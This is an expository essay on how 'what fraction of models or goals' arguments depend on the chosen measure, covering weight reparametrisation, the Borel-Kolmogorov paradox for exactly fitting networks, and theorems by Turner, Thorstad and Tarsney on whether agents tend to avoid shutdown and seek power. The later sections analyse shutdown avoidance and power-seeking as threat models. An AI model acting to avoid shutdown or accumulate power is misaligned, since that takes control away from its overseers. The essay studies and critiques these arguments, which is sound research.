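If w is uniform, a quarter of these models have a w of at most 1/4. Suppose a programmer instead writes w = v² and makes v uniform between 0 and 1. The family contains the same functions, but w is at most 1/4 whenever v is at most 1/2, which is true of half the models. With w = v^138 the share is about 99%, and with w = v^0.3 it is about 1%.

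Ordinary design choices have effects similar to putting v^138 in a network, which no one would do. Two stacked layers with single weights a and b compute f(x) = abx. When a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the slope ab is at most 1/4 in about 60% of cases. With three layers, the figure is 84%. The slope ranges from 0 to 1 however many layers there are, so the extra layers add no new functions.

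A developer's choice between w and v can affect which function training finds. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each adjustable number in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the error. By the chain rule, a small gradient descent step on v changes w by 4w times as much as a step on w would. When w is 0.01, a step on v moves the function only a twenty-fifth as far. So if the question is what training will produce, we have a reason to prefer the description that the developer uses.

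### Rescaling a ReLU network

Most discussions of "the volume of weight space" concern larger networks, where many settings of the weights compute the same function. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c. In a network with no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input), we can therefore multiply all the weights going into a layer of ReLUs by c and divide all the weights coming out of it by c without changing the function the network computes.

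Rescaling generally changes the volume. If the layer has n incoming and m outgoing weights, rescaling stretches n directions by c and shrinks m directions by c, so it multiplies volumes by c^(n−m). For example, a network with 100 inputs, ten ReLUs and one output has n = 1,000 and m = 10. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones turns any region of weight space into one that contains exactly the same functions but has 2^990, or about 10^298, times the volume.

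Laurent Dinh, Razvan Pascanu, Samy Bengio and Yoshua Bengio used this rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). Many researchers believed that networks do well on new data when training ends in a wide, flat region of weight space, where small changes to the weights hardly increase the error. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make the region around a good network arbitrarily sharp without changing any of the network's outputs. They also considered measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly the same error. They showed that this volume is infinite for every solution with nonzero weights in both layers, so it can't distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

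A network with one ReLU shows where the infinity comes from. If the incoming weight a, the outgoing weight b and the input are all positive, the network multiplies its input by ab. The weights that give a slope between 1 and 2 form a strip of width 1/a at each value of a. Between a = 1/M and a = M, the strip has area 2 ln M, which grows without limit as M does. A fraction of weight space therefore needs a boundary or a probability distribution on the weights. A natural choice is the distribution from which programmers draw the initial weights, but then the fraction describes networks before training.

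### No ordinary volume for functions

Counting functions directly would avoid the duplicates. But if the inputs are real numbers, the functions form an infinite-dimensional space, and nothing like ordinary volume exists there. No definition of volume on that space can both stay the same when we slide a set and give every ball a volume that is neither zero nor infinite.

Take functions on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two of them be the root mean square of the gap between their values. Consider the sine waves (1/√2) sin(2πnx) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each is at distance 1/2 from the zero function, and any two are about 0.71 apart. So the balls of radius 1/4 around these waves don't overlap, and they all fit inside the ball of radius 1 around the zero function. Sliding turns any one of the small balls into any other, so all have the same volume. There are then two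 cases:

- If the small balls have positive volume, the large ball contains infinitely many of them and has infinite volume.
- If they have zero volume, the whole space has zero volume too, because countably many balls of that size are enough to cover it.

This is essentially the infinite lottery problem, with balls in place of tickets. It doesn't arise in a space with finitely many dimensions, because only finitely many of the small balls fit inside the large one.

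Probability measures on function space exist. For example, drawing a network's weights at random defines one over the functions the network can compute. But such a measure gives some regions more probability than others of the same shape, and someone has to choose which regions get more.

The proof doesn't apply to language models, because a fixed vocabulary and context limit leave finitely many possible prompts. If there are also finitely many possible answers, we can give every function from prompts to answers the same probability. But like the coin-toss measure on bits, this uniform measure rules out learning from experience, so a model's answers to a million test prompts would give us no information about its answer to the next one.

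### Fractions that survive

Some claims don't depend on the description. In the one-weight network, w is exactly 1/4 with probability 0 whether w or v is uniform. In general, suppose we change coordinates by a smooth rule with a smooth inverse. The new volume of a set is the integral, over the old set, of the factor by which the rule stretches each small piece. An integral over a set of volume zero is zero, so null sets stay null and their complements keep probability 1. But a fraction strictly between 0 and 1 can change to any other value in that range, as w = v^k shows with different values of k.

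The smoothness matters. The *Cantor set* is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Its length is zero, but a stretching of the interval that is continuous and invertible, though not smooth, can turn it into a set of length 1/2.

The change also has to be invertible, and the step from weights to functions isn't. Take f(x) = b·ReLU(ax) for positive inputs x, with a and b uniform between −1 and 1. When a is negative, the ReLU returns 0, so half of all weight settings give the zero function. If we instead make the slope uniform between −1 and 1, the zero function has probability 0. A claim that holds for almost all functions can therefore be false for half of all weight settings.

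Descriptions can also differ in the probabilities they give conditional on a set, even when they all assign that set probability zero. This is the subject of the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox.

Unlike a fraction of zero, a tiny fraction can become nearly one under a mild change of description. Imagine a network with 1,000 weights, each between 0 and 1, and consider the settings whose average weight is below 0.4. If the weights are uniform and independent, their average is almost always very close to 0.5, and fewer than one setting in 10^27 has an average below 0.4. If each weight is instead the square of a uniform number, the average is almost always close to 1/3, and nearly every setting has an average below 0.4, with fewer than one exception in 10^11. Squaring changes any single weight only mildly, but the effects accumulate over a thousand weights.

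Changing the measure can increase a set's share by at most a factor of M if the new measure is nowhere more than M times as dense as the old one. If M is a million, for example, a fraction of 10^-100 can grow to at most 10^-94. But M can be enormous for a model with thousands or billions of weights, because modest factors for each weight multiply together.

### Topologically large, but of measure zero

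Mathematicians have another notion of "almost all" that doesn't use a measure. A set is *nowhere dense* if every interval contains a smaller interval that misses the set. A union of countably many nowhere dense sets counts as topologically small, or *meagre*, and its complement counts as large. A topologically large set can still have length zero.

To construct an example, we list the ratios of whole numbers between 0 and 1 and put an interval of length 1/20 around the first, 1/40 around the second, and so on, halving the length each time. Together the intervals cover at most a tenth of the length, but every stretch of the line between 0 and 1 contains some of these ratios and therefore parts of the intervals, so the points they miss form a nowhere dense set. We repeat the construction with intervals of total length 1/100, 1/1,000, and so on, and keep only the points covered every time. These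 points have total length zero, because they fit inside covers as short as we like. But the set is topologically large, because each of the other points belongs to one of countably many nowhere dense sets.

Mathematicians use the word "generic" for both kinds of largeness, so a theorem that generic networks have some property may not imply anything about probabilities. Harmful networks can also have measure zero even if every network has a harmful one arbitrarily close to it in weight space. Topological size has the advantage of staying the same under any continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse, including the one that stretches the Cantor set, and it makes sense in the function space that has no ordinary volume.

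### Goals and map projections

The 2026 forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* applies Bertrand's paradox to the goals of future AI systems. Its author wrote it at the AFFINE Superintelligence Seminar, which *affine a retrospective* describes as an intensive retreat for thirty participants on the fundamental difficulties of AI alignment.

According to the post, many arguments about superintelligence implicitly assume something like a uniform distribution over its possible goals. But a goal is only one simplified description of a complicated mind, much as a midpoint is one description of a chord. The proportions depend on which description we use, which the post compares to the way Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map. "Random" has no meaning until we know something about the sampling process. The author is sceptical of anyone who confidently predicts an AI's motives,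 whether optimistic or pessimistic, and would rather people argued about the processes that select those motives.

The comparison with maps is helpful but slightly misleading, because a set of goals has no true size. We can say that the Mercator projection distorts the sizes of Africa and Greenland because Africa is actually about 14 times as large. For goals, the closest equivalent to true sizes would be the probabilities that developers' actual methods produce AIs with various goals, and nobody knows those probabilities yet.

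A commenter answers that the same problem arises in choosing a probability distribution over possible minds. The commenter thinks that almost none of the many possible distributions give a large share of the probability to minds that value human happiness, and that making friendly AIs likely would require building a lot of specific information into the distribution. The author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection.

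Both have a point. "Almost none" of the distributions is a fraction of an even larger space, so it needs a measure too. But the commenter's point about information doesn't depend on that fraction. If friendliness takes a long and detailed description, a simple choice of coordinates seems unlikely to favour it by luck. In the example with 1,000 weights, a simple change can favour some sets enormously, but a low average weight is also a very simple property. So the disagreement is partly about how much information it takes to specify friendliness and how much of that information training supplies.

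The author's other reply is an analogy with biology. The author supposes that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs. Evolution still produced many such animals with legs, because it selected for them. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably selects against killing people, so the author thinks the sample space alone can't support strong claims.

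The commenter also doubts that anyone can refuse to assign a probability. Suppose someone would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and costs one cent if it doesn't. The commenter says that this person has an implied probability distribution. But someone who cares only about the expected payoff would accept the bet at any probability of survival above about one in 100 billion, so accepting it is compatible with the wide intervals that imprecise probability allows. The author admits to having implied probabilities, but is more reluctant to bet near even odds.

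Another commenter objects that the post's reasoning would rule out probabilities for any novel situation. The author replies with a narrower claim, that Bayesian reasoning doesn't determine where prior probabilities should come from and that counting goals is a poor way to get them. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the arguments are from how developers train AI systems.

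## The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox and models that fit the data exactly

The question "of the models that fit the training data perfectly, what fraction is safe?" asks for a conditional probability. The usual definition is the ratio formula:

P(B given A) = P(A and B)/P(A)

The probability of B given A is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of A. For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is (1/6)/(1/2), or 1/3. But if A has probability zero, so does "A and B", and the formula gives 0/0. This happens whenever someone measures a continuous quantity and records an exact value, because each exact value had probability zero beforehand.

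One fix is to enlarge A slightly so that it has positive probability, apply the formula, and then shrink the enlarged set back to A. But the answer can depend on the shape of the enlarged sets, which is called the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox after the mathematician Émile Borel and later Kolmogorov, who noticed it.

### Two distributions on one circle

Suppose a point lands on the surface of a perfectly spherical Earth, with equal probability for equal areas. We learn that the point lies on the great circle made up of the Greenwich meridian and the 180° meridian. How likely is it to be within 30° of the equator?

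- *Approach the circle as an equator.* Any great circle can serve as an equator if we redraw the coordinates. We enlarge it to a thin band of all points within a small distance of it. The band is equally wide all the way round, so the distribution along the circle is uniform. The parts within 30° of the Earth's actual equator make up 120° of the circle's 360°, so the probability is 1/3.
- *Approach the circle as a meridian.* We enlarge it to all points within a small angle of longitude. This gives two thin wedges, like slices of an orange, that narrow to nothing at the poles. One degree of longitude is about 111 km wide at the equator but only about 56 km at 60° north. The width is proportional to the cosine of the latitude, and so is the probability density along the circle. The probability is therefore sin 30°, or 1/2.

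A uniform distribution on every meridian circle would crowd points around the poles, even though it looks right because a sphere has no special directions. Half of the Earth's surface lies within 30° of the equator, but each circle would have only 1/3 of its probability there, and so would the whole Earth.

### Families of events

Kolmogorov concluded that we can't condition on a single event of probability zero in isolation. We can condition on it only as one member of a family of events that partition the whole space. The meridian circles form one such family (apart from the two poles, which they share), and the circles parallel to a given great circle form another. The conditional probabilities have to average back to the original ones:

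P(B) = ∫ P(B given cell c) dQ(c)

Here Q is the probability distribution over cells. Mathematicians call this division of one measure into separate measures on the cells a *disintegration*. The formula holds with the cosine distribution on meridians and the uniform distribution on parallels.

Choosing a family of cells still doesn't quite determine the distribution on any one cell. Each cell has probability zero, so changing the distribution on one of them leaves the average the same. Wenmackers quotes the philosopher Michael Rescorla's point that even all the unconditional probabilities, together with the null event itself, don't fix the conditional ones. In practice, people choose distributions that vary continuously from cell to cell.

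*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), a history of Kolmogorov's 1933 book, notes that Borel had required a family of events of probability zero to be approximated by events of positive probability. It argues that this requirement is necessary to rule out nonsense, and describes a case in which Kolmogorov's rule gives an event probability zero conditional on itself.

Statisticians can often ignore the problem because they condition on the observed value of a variable. According to *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026), small intervals around that value provide a natural way to take the limit, whereas an arbitrary null event has no such intervals.

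### One proposition, two credences

Jaynes thought the phrase "great circle" was ambiguous until someone specified the limit that produces it. An obvious objection is that the point lies on the same circle whichever limit is used. If two descriptions are true in exactly the same circumstances, it seems learning one should have the same effect as learning the other.

*The Borel-Kolmogorov paradox is your paradox too* (Meehan and Zhang 2020) develops this objection for physical probabilities. Two projectiles hit obstacles and leave with independent speeds X and Y, each uniform between 0 and 1 metre per second. The probability that X exceeds 1/2, given that the speeds are equal, depends on what "nearly equal" means. If it means that the difference is small, the probability is 1/2. If it means that the ratio is close to 1, fast pairs can differ by more than slow pairs, and the probability rises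 to 3/4. Always using the difference doesn't settle the matter, because people who measured speed on a logarithmic scale would treat our ratios as differences.

Meehan and Zhang conclude that two attractive principles conflict:

- *Uniqueness:* the description of the set-up determines the conditional probability.
- *Equivalence:* conditions that are necessarily true together give the same conditional probability.

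In *Some epistemological ramifications of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox*, Rescorla (2015) gives up the second principle for beliefs. He compares the paradox to Gottlob Frege's puzzles about identity. Someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star can rationally believe different things about each, although both are Venus. Rescorla argues that the way we represent an event can similarly affect the probabilities we rationally assign.

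Other defenders of Kolmogorov make every conditional probability relative to a family of events. Meehan and Zhang count Jaynes and the philosophers Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei among them. On this view, conditioning on a circle as one of the meridians and conditioning on it as one of the parallels are different conditions, even though the circle is the same. Meridians all meet at the poles and parallels never meet, so no relabelling of the points on the sphere can turn one family into the other.

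A bet shows why the family can matter to a rational person. Suppose someone will soon learn which meridian circle the point is on. She pays 50 cents, a fair price, for a ticket that pays $1 if the point is within 30° of the equator. If she then switches to a uniform distribution on the circle, she values the ticket at 33 cents and will sell it for that, losing 17 cents whichever circle it is. The cosine distribution keeps the value at 50 cents. *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2017) proves that Kolmogorov's rule is the only way of updating that avoids a sure loss in learning situations of this kind.

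This answer seems good for someone who knows what else she might have learned, but it doesn't help someone who is told only that the point is on a certain circle. Meehan and Zhang report that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld made this complaint about Kolmogorov's theory, arguing that a statistician who learns that X equals Y has to come up with some distribution for X.

Changing the theory of probability doesn't help much either. Some theories take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, but Meehan and Zhang point out that these theories allow every answer that a limit could give. In theories with infinitesimal probabilities, the answer typically depends on the choice of ultrafilter.

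Meehan and Zhang would rather give up Uniqueness. They think one true physical probability exists but depends on facts the puzzle leaves out. In an example from statistical mechanics, a particle moves randomly back and forth, and we want the probability that it is moving fast when it is at a certain point. We can fix the time and let the position vary slightly, or fix the position and let the time vary slightly. The second method gives a higher probability, because a fast particle is more likely to cross the point during a short interval. This higher probability also matches the share of fast crossings in one long recording, so the second method is the right one for predicting that share.

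### Adding a distance

Another approach is to specify how to measure distance from the null event. In *The lion in the attic* (2020), Bungert and Wacker use ordinary Euclidean distance to define a standard answer. But when the measured quantity is a ratio, they first choose coordinates that include the ratio, which changes the answer.

Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, make the distance an explicit part of the model. They prove that the conditional distribution is then unique whenever their limit exists. Distance along the Earth's surface gives the uniform distribution on every great circle, while distance on a flat map with latitude and longitude as coordinates gives the cosine distribution on meridians.

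They also simulated a case where one measure of distance is correct. A body has a random orientation, and a sensor measures it with some error. A second instrument accepts only trials in which the body's compass direction is very close to a fixed value. It measures "close" either as an angle in space or as a difference between compass readings. The two measures diverge when the body points steeply up or down.

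An analyst then calculates an interval that should contain the body's true upward or downward tilt 90% of the time. In 2,000 trials at each noise level, the intervals were reliable when the analyst used the same distance as the instrument. They could be unreliable when the analyst used the other distance, especially if the sensor was noisy. So an analyst who misunderstands how the instrument selected the cases can get the wrong conditional distribution, even when the condition is true and the calculation is valid.

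### Exact fits as a null set

*Training loss* measures how far a model's outputs are from the outputs in the training data. If the outputs are real numbers and the loss is the squared error, the loss is zero only when every output exactly matches the data. Each training example therefore gives an equation that the weights must satisfy for the loss to be zero.

Fitting the data exactly means that a model's weights must satisfy a set of equations. If there are n real-valued weights, m independent equations usually leave a surface of n − m dimensions. This surface can contain infinitely many settings of the weights, but its n-dimensional volume is zero. If the weights have a probability density, the exact fits therefore have total probability zero, and dividing the probability of a safe exact fit by the probability of an exact fit gives 0/0.

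Some sets of exactly fitting models do have positive volume. For example, when the target output is zero, at least half of all settings of the network b·ReLU(ax) from the previous section fit exactly. A loss that only counts misclassifications can also be zero throughout a region with positive volume.

Language models usually can't reach zero loss, because the same opening words continue differently in different training texts. We could instead ask about the settings with the lowest possible loss, but they may well form a null set too.

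### A network with two weights

Consider the network

f(x) = uvx, with u and v independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

The training data consist of one example, in which the input 1 should give the output 1/4. The models that fit this example exactly are those with uv = 1/4. They form a curve in the unit square from (u, v) = (1/4, 1) to (1, 1/4), and the curve has zero area.

All of these settings compute the same function, x/4. The difference between them matters if we add a second input z, which was always zero in training, and let the full network compute uvx + uz. We call a setting safe if u is above 1/2, and ask what share of the exact fits is safe.

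*Thicken the curve by the error in uv.* We accept settings for which uv is within ε of 1/4. For a given u, the acceptable values of v form an interval of width 2ε/u, so the strip is twice as wide at u = 1/2 as at u = 1. As ε shrinks, the density of u becomes proportional to 1/u. The safe share is the integral of 1/u from 1/2 to 1 divided by the integral from 1/4 to 1:

ln 2/ln 4 = 1/2

*Thicken it by the error in v at fixed u.* We accept settings for which v is within ε of 1/(4u). The interval now has width 2ε for every u, apart from a negligible effect at the edge of the square. The density of u is uniform from 1/4 to 1, so the safe share is

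(1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4) = 2/3

Both strips shrink to the same curve, uv = 1/4. In Kolmogorov's terms, this curve belongs to two families. One is the curves uv = c for different values of c, and the other is copies of uv = 1/4 moved up or down. Each family splits the uniform distribution on the square into conditional distributions, one on each curve, and both sets average back to that uniform distribution.

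We can also think of each answer as the result of a procedure for finding exact or nearly exact fits.

| Procedure | Safe (u > 1/2) | u > 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw u and v, and keep the pair if uv is extremely close to 1/4 | 50% | 21% |
| Draw u, then set v to fit; discard the draw if v would exceed 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Draw v, then set u to fit; discard the draw if u would exceed 1 | 33% | 11% |
| Draw u and v, and keep the pair if it is extremely close to the curve in the square | 50% | 23% |
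| Draw u and v, then train both by gradient descent in tiny steps | 50% | 16% |

For the last row, tiny gradient descent steps on the squared error leave u² − v² almost unchanged, so the starting point determines where on the curve training ends. u finishes above 1/2 if and only if it starts above v. Three procedures give 50% only because they treat u and v alike, and they give different values for the share with u above 3/4.

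### Allowing a small loss

Real training usually stops at a small positive loss. The settings below some loss threshold typically have positive probability, so the ratio formula works. In the example, thresholds on the absolute, relative or squared error of the output all give 1/2 in the limit, because all three errors depend only on uv. This agreement is an advantage over measuring closeness in the weights.

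We still have to choose a distribution for the weights. If a programmer writes u = s² and makes s uniform, this change of parameters lowers the safe share from 50% to about 41%.

The size of the threshold can matter too. Suppose the training example's target output is 0, so u or v must be zero. The exact fits are then two sides of the square, and 90% of their length has one weight above 0.1. If we accept outputs up to 0.01, about 82% of the accepted settings have a weight above 0.1. If we accept outputs only up to one in a million, about 31% do. As the threshold shrinks further, this share tends to zero and the probability concentrates at the corner where both weights are zero. A fraction calculated for "almost zero loss" may therefore be far from its limit.

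### Using finite precision

Computers store only finitely many weight settings, so we could count the exact fits among them. If u and v are multiples of 1/2^k, then for any k of at least 2, only three settings fit exactly, those with u equal to 1/4, 1/2 or 1. One of the three is safe. If we store the weights to three decimal places instead, five settings fit exactly, including 0.4 × 0.625, and two of them are safe.

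A computer that rounds the product would accept more settings, and the thickness of the curve would then depend on the rounding rule. Meehan and Zhang find the same problem with their projectiles, where equal steps of speed and equal steps of kinetic energy give different answers even as the steps shrink. Finite precision therefore gives a definite fraction, but only after someone chooses the number format, the rounding rule and the weight of each setting. The format a lab uses determines the first two choices, but it doesn't make training equally likely to produce every setting.

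### Naming the process

A Bayesian can treat the training labels as observed values of a random variable. In the example, this means drawing a network at random and observing that it outputs 1/4 for the input 1. The family of events is then the curves uv = c, and the safe share is 1/2. This choice is principled, but it describes a developer who happens upon a network with the right output, whereas real developers choose the labels first and adjust the weights until the outputs match.

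We could instead ask how often a given training procedure produces a safe model. The procedure defines a probability distribution over the models it produces, so we don't need to condition on a null set, even if every model fits the data exactly. The answer depends on the distribution of initial weights, the step size, the order of the data and when training stops. Someone can look these up for an existing lab, but we have to guess them for future labs.

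The paradox can return if we then ask about trained models with one exact value of some continuous quantity. The fraction for one training procedure also may not hold for another, even with the same data and the same initial distribution. In the example, half of the exact fits are safe if the developer trains both weights. If the developer instead trains only v and discards runs that would need v above 1, two thirds are safe.

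## Claims about most possible goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain means would help an intelligent agent reach "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. This thesis, *instrumental convergence*, supports many warnings about AI. If it is true, even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might resist shutdown or compete with people for resources.

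Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the instrumental convergence thesis into the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals and the claim that such agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that warnings about catastrophe depend on a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

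All these claims depend on what "a wide range" of goals means. It can't just mean infinitely many goals. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. To say that more goals favour one act than the other, we need some way of weighing goals.

### Permuting the rewards

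In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) look for a meaning of "most goals" that doesn't rely on one preferred measure. Their agents act in a *Markov decision process*, an environment with finitely many states where the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function*, which gives each state a number, represents the agent's goal. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

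They define a state's power as, roughly, the reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from there on, averaged over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is an independent uniform number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. But this ranking depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

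Turner and colleagues therefore compare two options, a and b, as follows:

1. Take any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions.
2. Form all its *permutations*, which hand out the same rewards to the states in a different arrangement. Together they make up its *orbit*.
3. Count the permutations that favour a over b, and those that favour b over a.
4. Option a wins "for most" reward functions if the first count is at least as large as the second in every orbit.

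Each orbit of a reward function is finite, because finitely many states have finitely many arrangements. So although there are uncountably many reward functions, each step counts only finitely many of them. The orbits don't need to be weighted against each other, because a must win or tie the count in every one. Therefore, a is at least as likely as b to be the better option under every probability distribution that treats the states symmetrically. A single orbit usually has probability zero under such a distribution, like a great circle in the Borel-Kolmogorov paradox, but here the symmetry gives its members equal weight.

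The main theorems give conditions under which one option wins. Option a *contains a copy* of option b if we can swap some pairs of states so that everything the agent could do after b turns into something it could do after a. Now take a reward function that favours b, and swap the rewards of the same pairs of states. Whatever made b attractive is now available after a, so the new reward function favours a. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour a as favour b. (The full theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the relevant states by some third action.)

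Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, but a second theorem needs less symmetry. It covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which depends only on where they end up. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of at least three states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. Permanent shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, so ending up elsewhere means avoiding it altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many environments such agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions over the game's states favour dodging the nearest ghost, although few of them resemble the usual score.

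Optimal behaviour can relate differently to avoiding shutdown than to seeking power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over reward functions, so a minority with a lot to gain can raise it.

### A case with three outcomes

Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on and then choose between playing chess and proving theorems. Without ties, these three outcomes can be ranked in six ways. The AI shuts down only if shutdown ranks first, which happens in two of the rankings, so the other four favour staying on.

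In either ranking that puts shutdown first, swapping shutdown with chess gives a ranking that favours staying on, and swapping it with theorems gives another. Each ranking that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to two that don't, which explains the ratio.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, apply the same arithmetic to a choice between a ghost, an apple and a cherry, and extend it to agents that aren't optimal. They call a decision procedure *retargetable* if permuting its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every setting that leads to the first set has n permutations that lead to the second, none of them shared with another such setting. Then in each orbit (all the permutations of a given setting), at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. A simple learning algorithm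 that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and picks the best one is retargetable, but a procedure that makes the same choice whatever its settings is not.

In Turner and Tadepalli's example of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the result depends on what we permute. The player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If an agent chooses its first action by the reward attached to that action, four fifths of the rankings favour something other than climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli then suppose that the agent will die unless it climbs down. Most rankings of first actions now lead to death, but most rankings of the eventual outcomes favour staying alive. Both counts are correct, but as in Bertrand's paradox, two descriptions of the same choice lead to different answers.

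### Dividing up the outcomes

The count also changes if we divide the outcomes differently. Suppose the AI controls a robot that can shut down in any of four parking bays, and we count each bay as a separate outcome. With chess and theorems, there are now six outcomes and 720 rankings. A parking bay comes first in 480 of them, so only a third favour staying on. In general, with k ways to be shut down and m things to do while on, the share of rankings that favours staying on is m/(m + k).

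This assumes that the robot can choose its bay. If chance picks the bay, the robot has to compare its best activity with the average value of the four bays, so a ranking of the outcomes is no longer enough to determine its preference. If all six values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it prefers to stay on with probability 35/48, or about 73%. Splitting shutdown into four bays can therefore lower the share of goals that favor staying on from 67% to 33% if the robot chooses the bay, or raise it to 73% if chance does.

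Permuting the rewards treats "off in bay 3" as just as different from "off in bay 2" as from "proving theorems". One might object that no sensible robot would care which bay it parks in. If we allow only permutations that keep the four bays together with a single value, we are back to four out of six. The theorem doesn't determine which permutations to allow, because that depends on which differences the agent is likely to care about.

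Thorstad's *Dreamland problem* uses this dependence against the argument from shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If this Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues then have two options:

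- They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. In that case the danger has an easy fix, because we can tell agents about Dreamland.
- They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and the fact that ordinary shutdown is only one state tells us little about whether agents will avoid it.

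The second horn seems more serious. A possible answer to the first is that an agent outside Dreamland could presumably build a similar machine and count sheep on it. A detailed enough description of the outside world would then include a copy of Dreamland, along with much else. The comparison favours Dreamland only when we describe its interior in more detail than the rest of the world. But a defender who gives this answer has to admit that the original result also depended on how much detail we gave each side. A description with one shutdown state and thousands of ways to continue a game already favours staying on.

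### What permuted goals say about an actual agent

Thorstad's other objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, no matter how many permutations of its values would have led it to do something else. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those permutations.

He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers makes robbery attractive, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations of the values, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. But having more crimes to choose from hasn't made him more likely to commit one.

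This objection succeeds against anyone who reads "most permutations favour staying on" as "an AI will probably want to stay on". Turner and colleagues don't quite read it that way. They acknowledge that their definition weights every permutation in an orbit equally, that some may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that specifying one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how designers choose rewards and what agents learn from them, which their model doesn't include.

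In the case with three outcomes, shutdown has even odds of ranking first if each ranking that puts it first is twice as likely as each of the others. With a million ways to stay on and one way to shut down, each ranking that puts shutdown first would have to be a million times as likely as each of the others. A factor of a million is only about 20 bits of information, because 20 yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility in a million. A huge majority of permutations is therefore weak evidence about a system whose developers have put far more than 20 bits into its goals, if that information reached the goals and was about the right thing.

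Thorstad also points out that power in this technical sense needn't threaten anyone. An agent that wants to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea has reason to keep its options open. Showing that an agent would disempower humans takes a further argument about what it wants and what it would do to get it.

### Random utility functions

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis with fewer assumptions about the environment. It considers an agent that moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises its expected utility.

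To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, Tarsney draws the utility function at random. He doesn't choose one distribution but allows any that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetry:* the probability stays the same if we permute the utilities among the outcomes.
- *Regularity:* every region of positive volume in the space of utility functions has positive probability, so the distribution rules out no kind of goal in advance.
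- *Non-uniformity:* the agent has probability zero of being indifferent between all outcomes.

The utilities of different outcomes needn't be independent. Symmetry has the same effect as counting permutations equally in Turner and colleagues' definition, and regularity turns some ties into strict inequalities.

Tarsney understands power as the range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) an agent can bring about. He makes this precise in four ways and asks how a random agent chooses between a more powerful position and a less powerful one.

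| The stronger position's lotteries | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Include all of the weaker position's lotteries and some others | Chooses the stronger position more often than not |
| Extend beyond the weaker position's lotteries in every direction | Chooses the stronger position with probability 1 |
| Include a permuted copy of the weaker position's lotteries and some others | Chooses the stronger position at least half the time |
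| Extend beyond a permuted copy in every direction | Chooses the stronger position more often than not |

The results about inclusion depend much less on the measure than the other results do. Suppose the robot can stay on for now and still shut down later in any bay, and its utility doesn't depend on when it shuts down. Then staying on is at least as good as shutting down now for every utility function, however many parking bays we count. We need a measure only to say how often staying on is strictly better.

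Tarsney argues that several of Bostrom's examples fit this pattern, at least roughly. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same lottery it would have got by dying. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Money and computing power may widen the range of available lotteries in every direction. If they do, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to get them.

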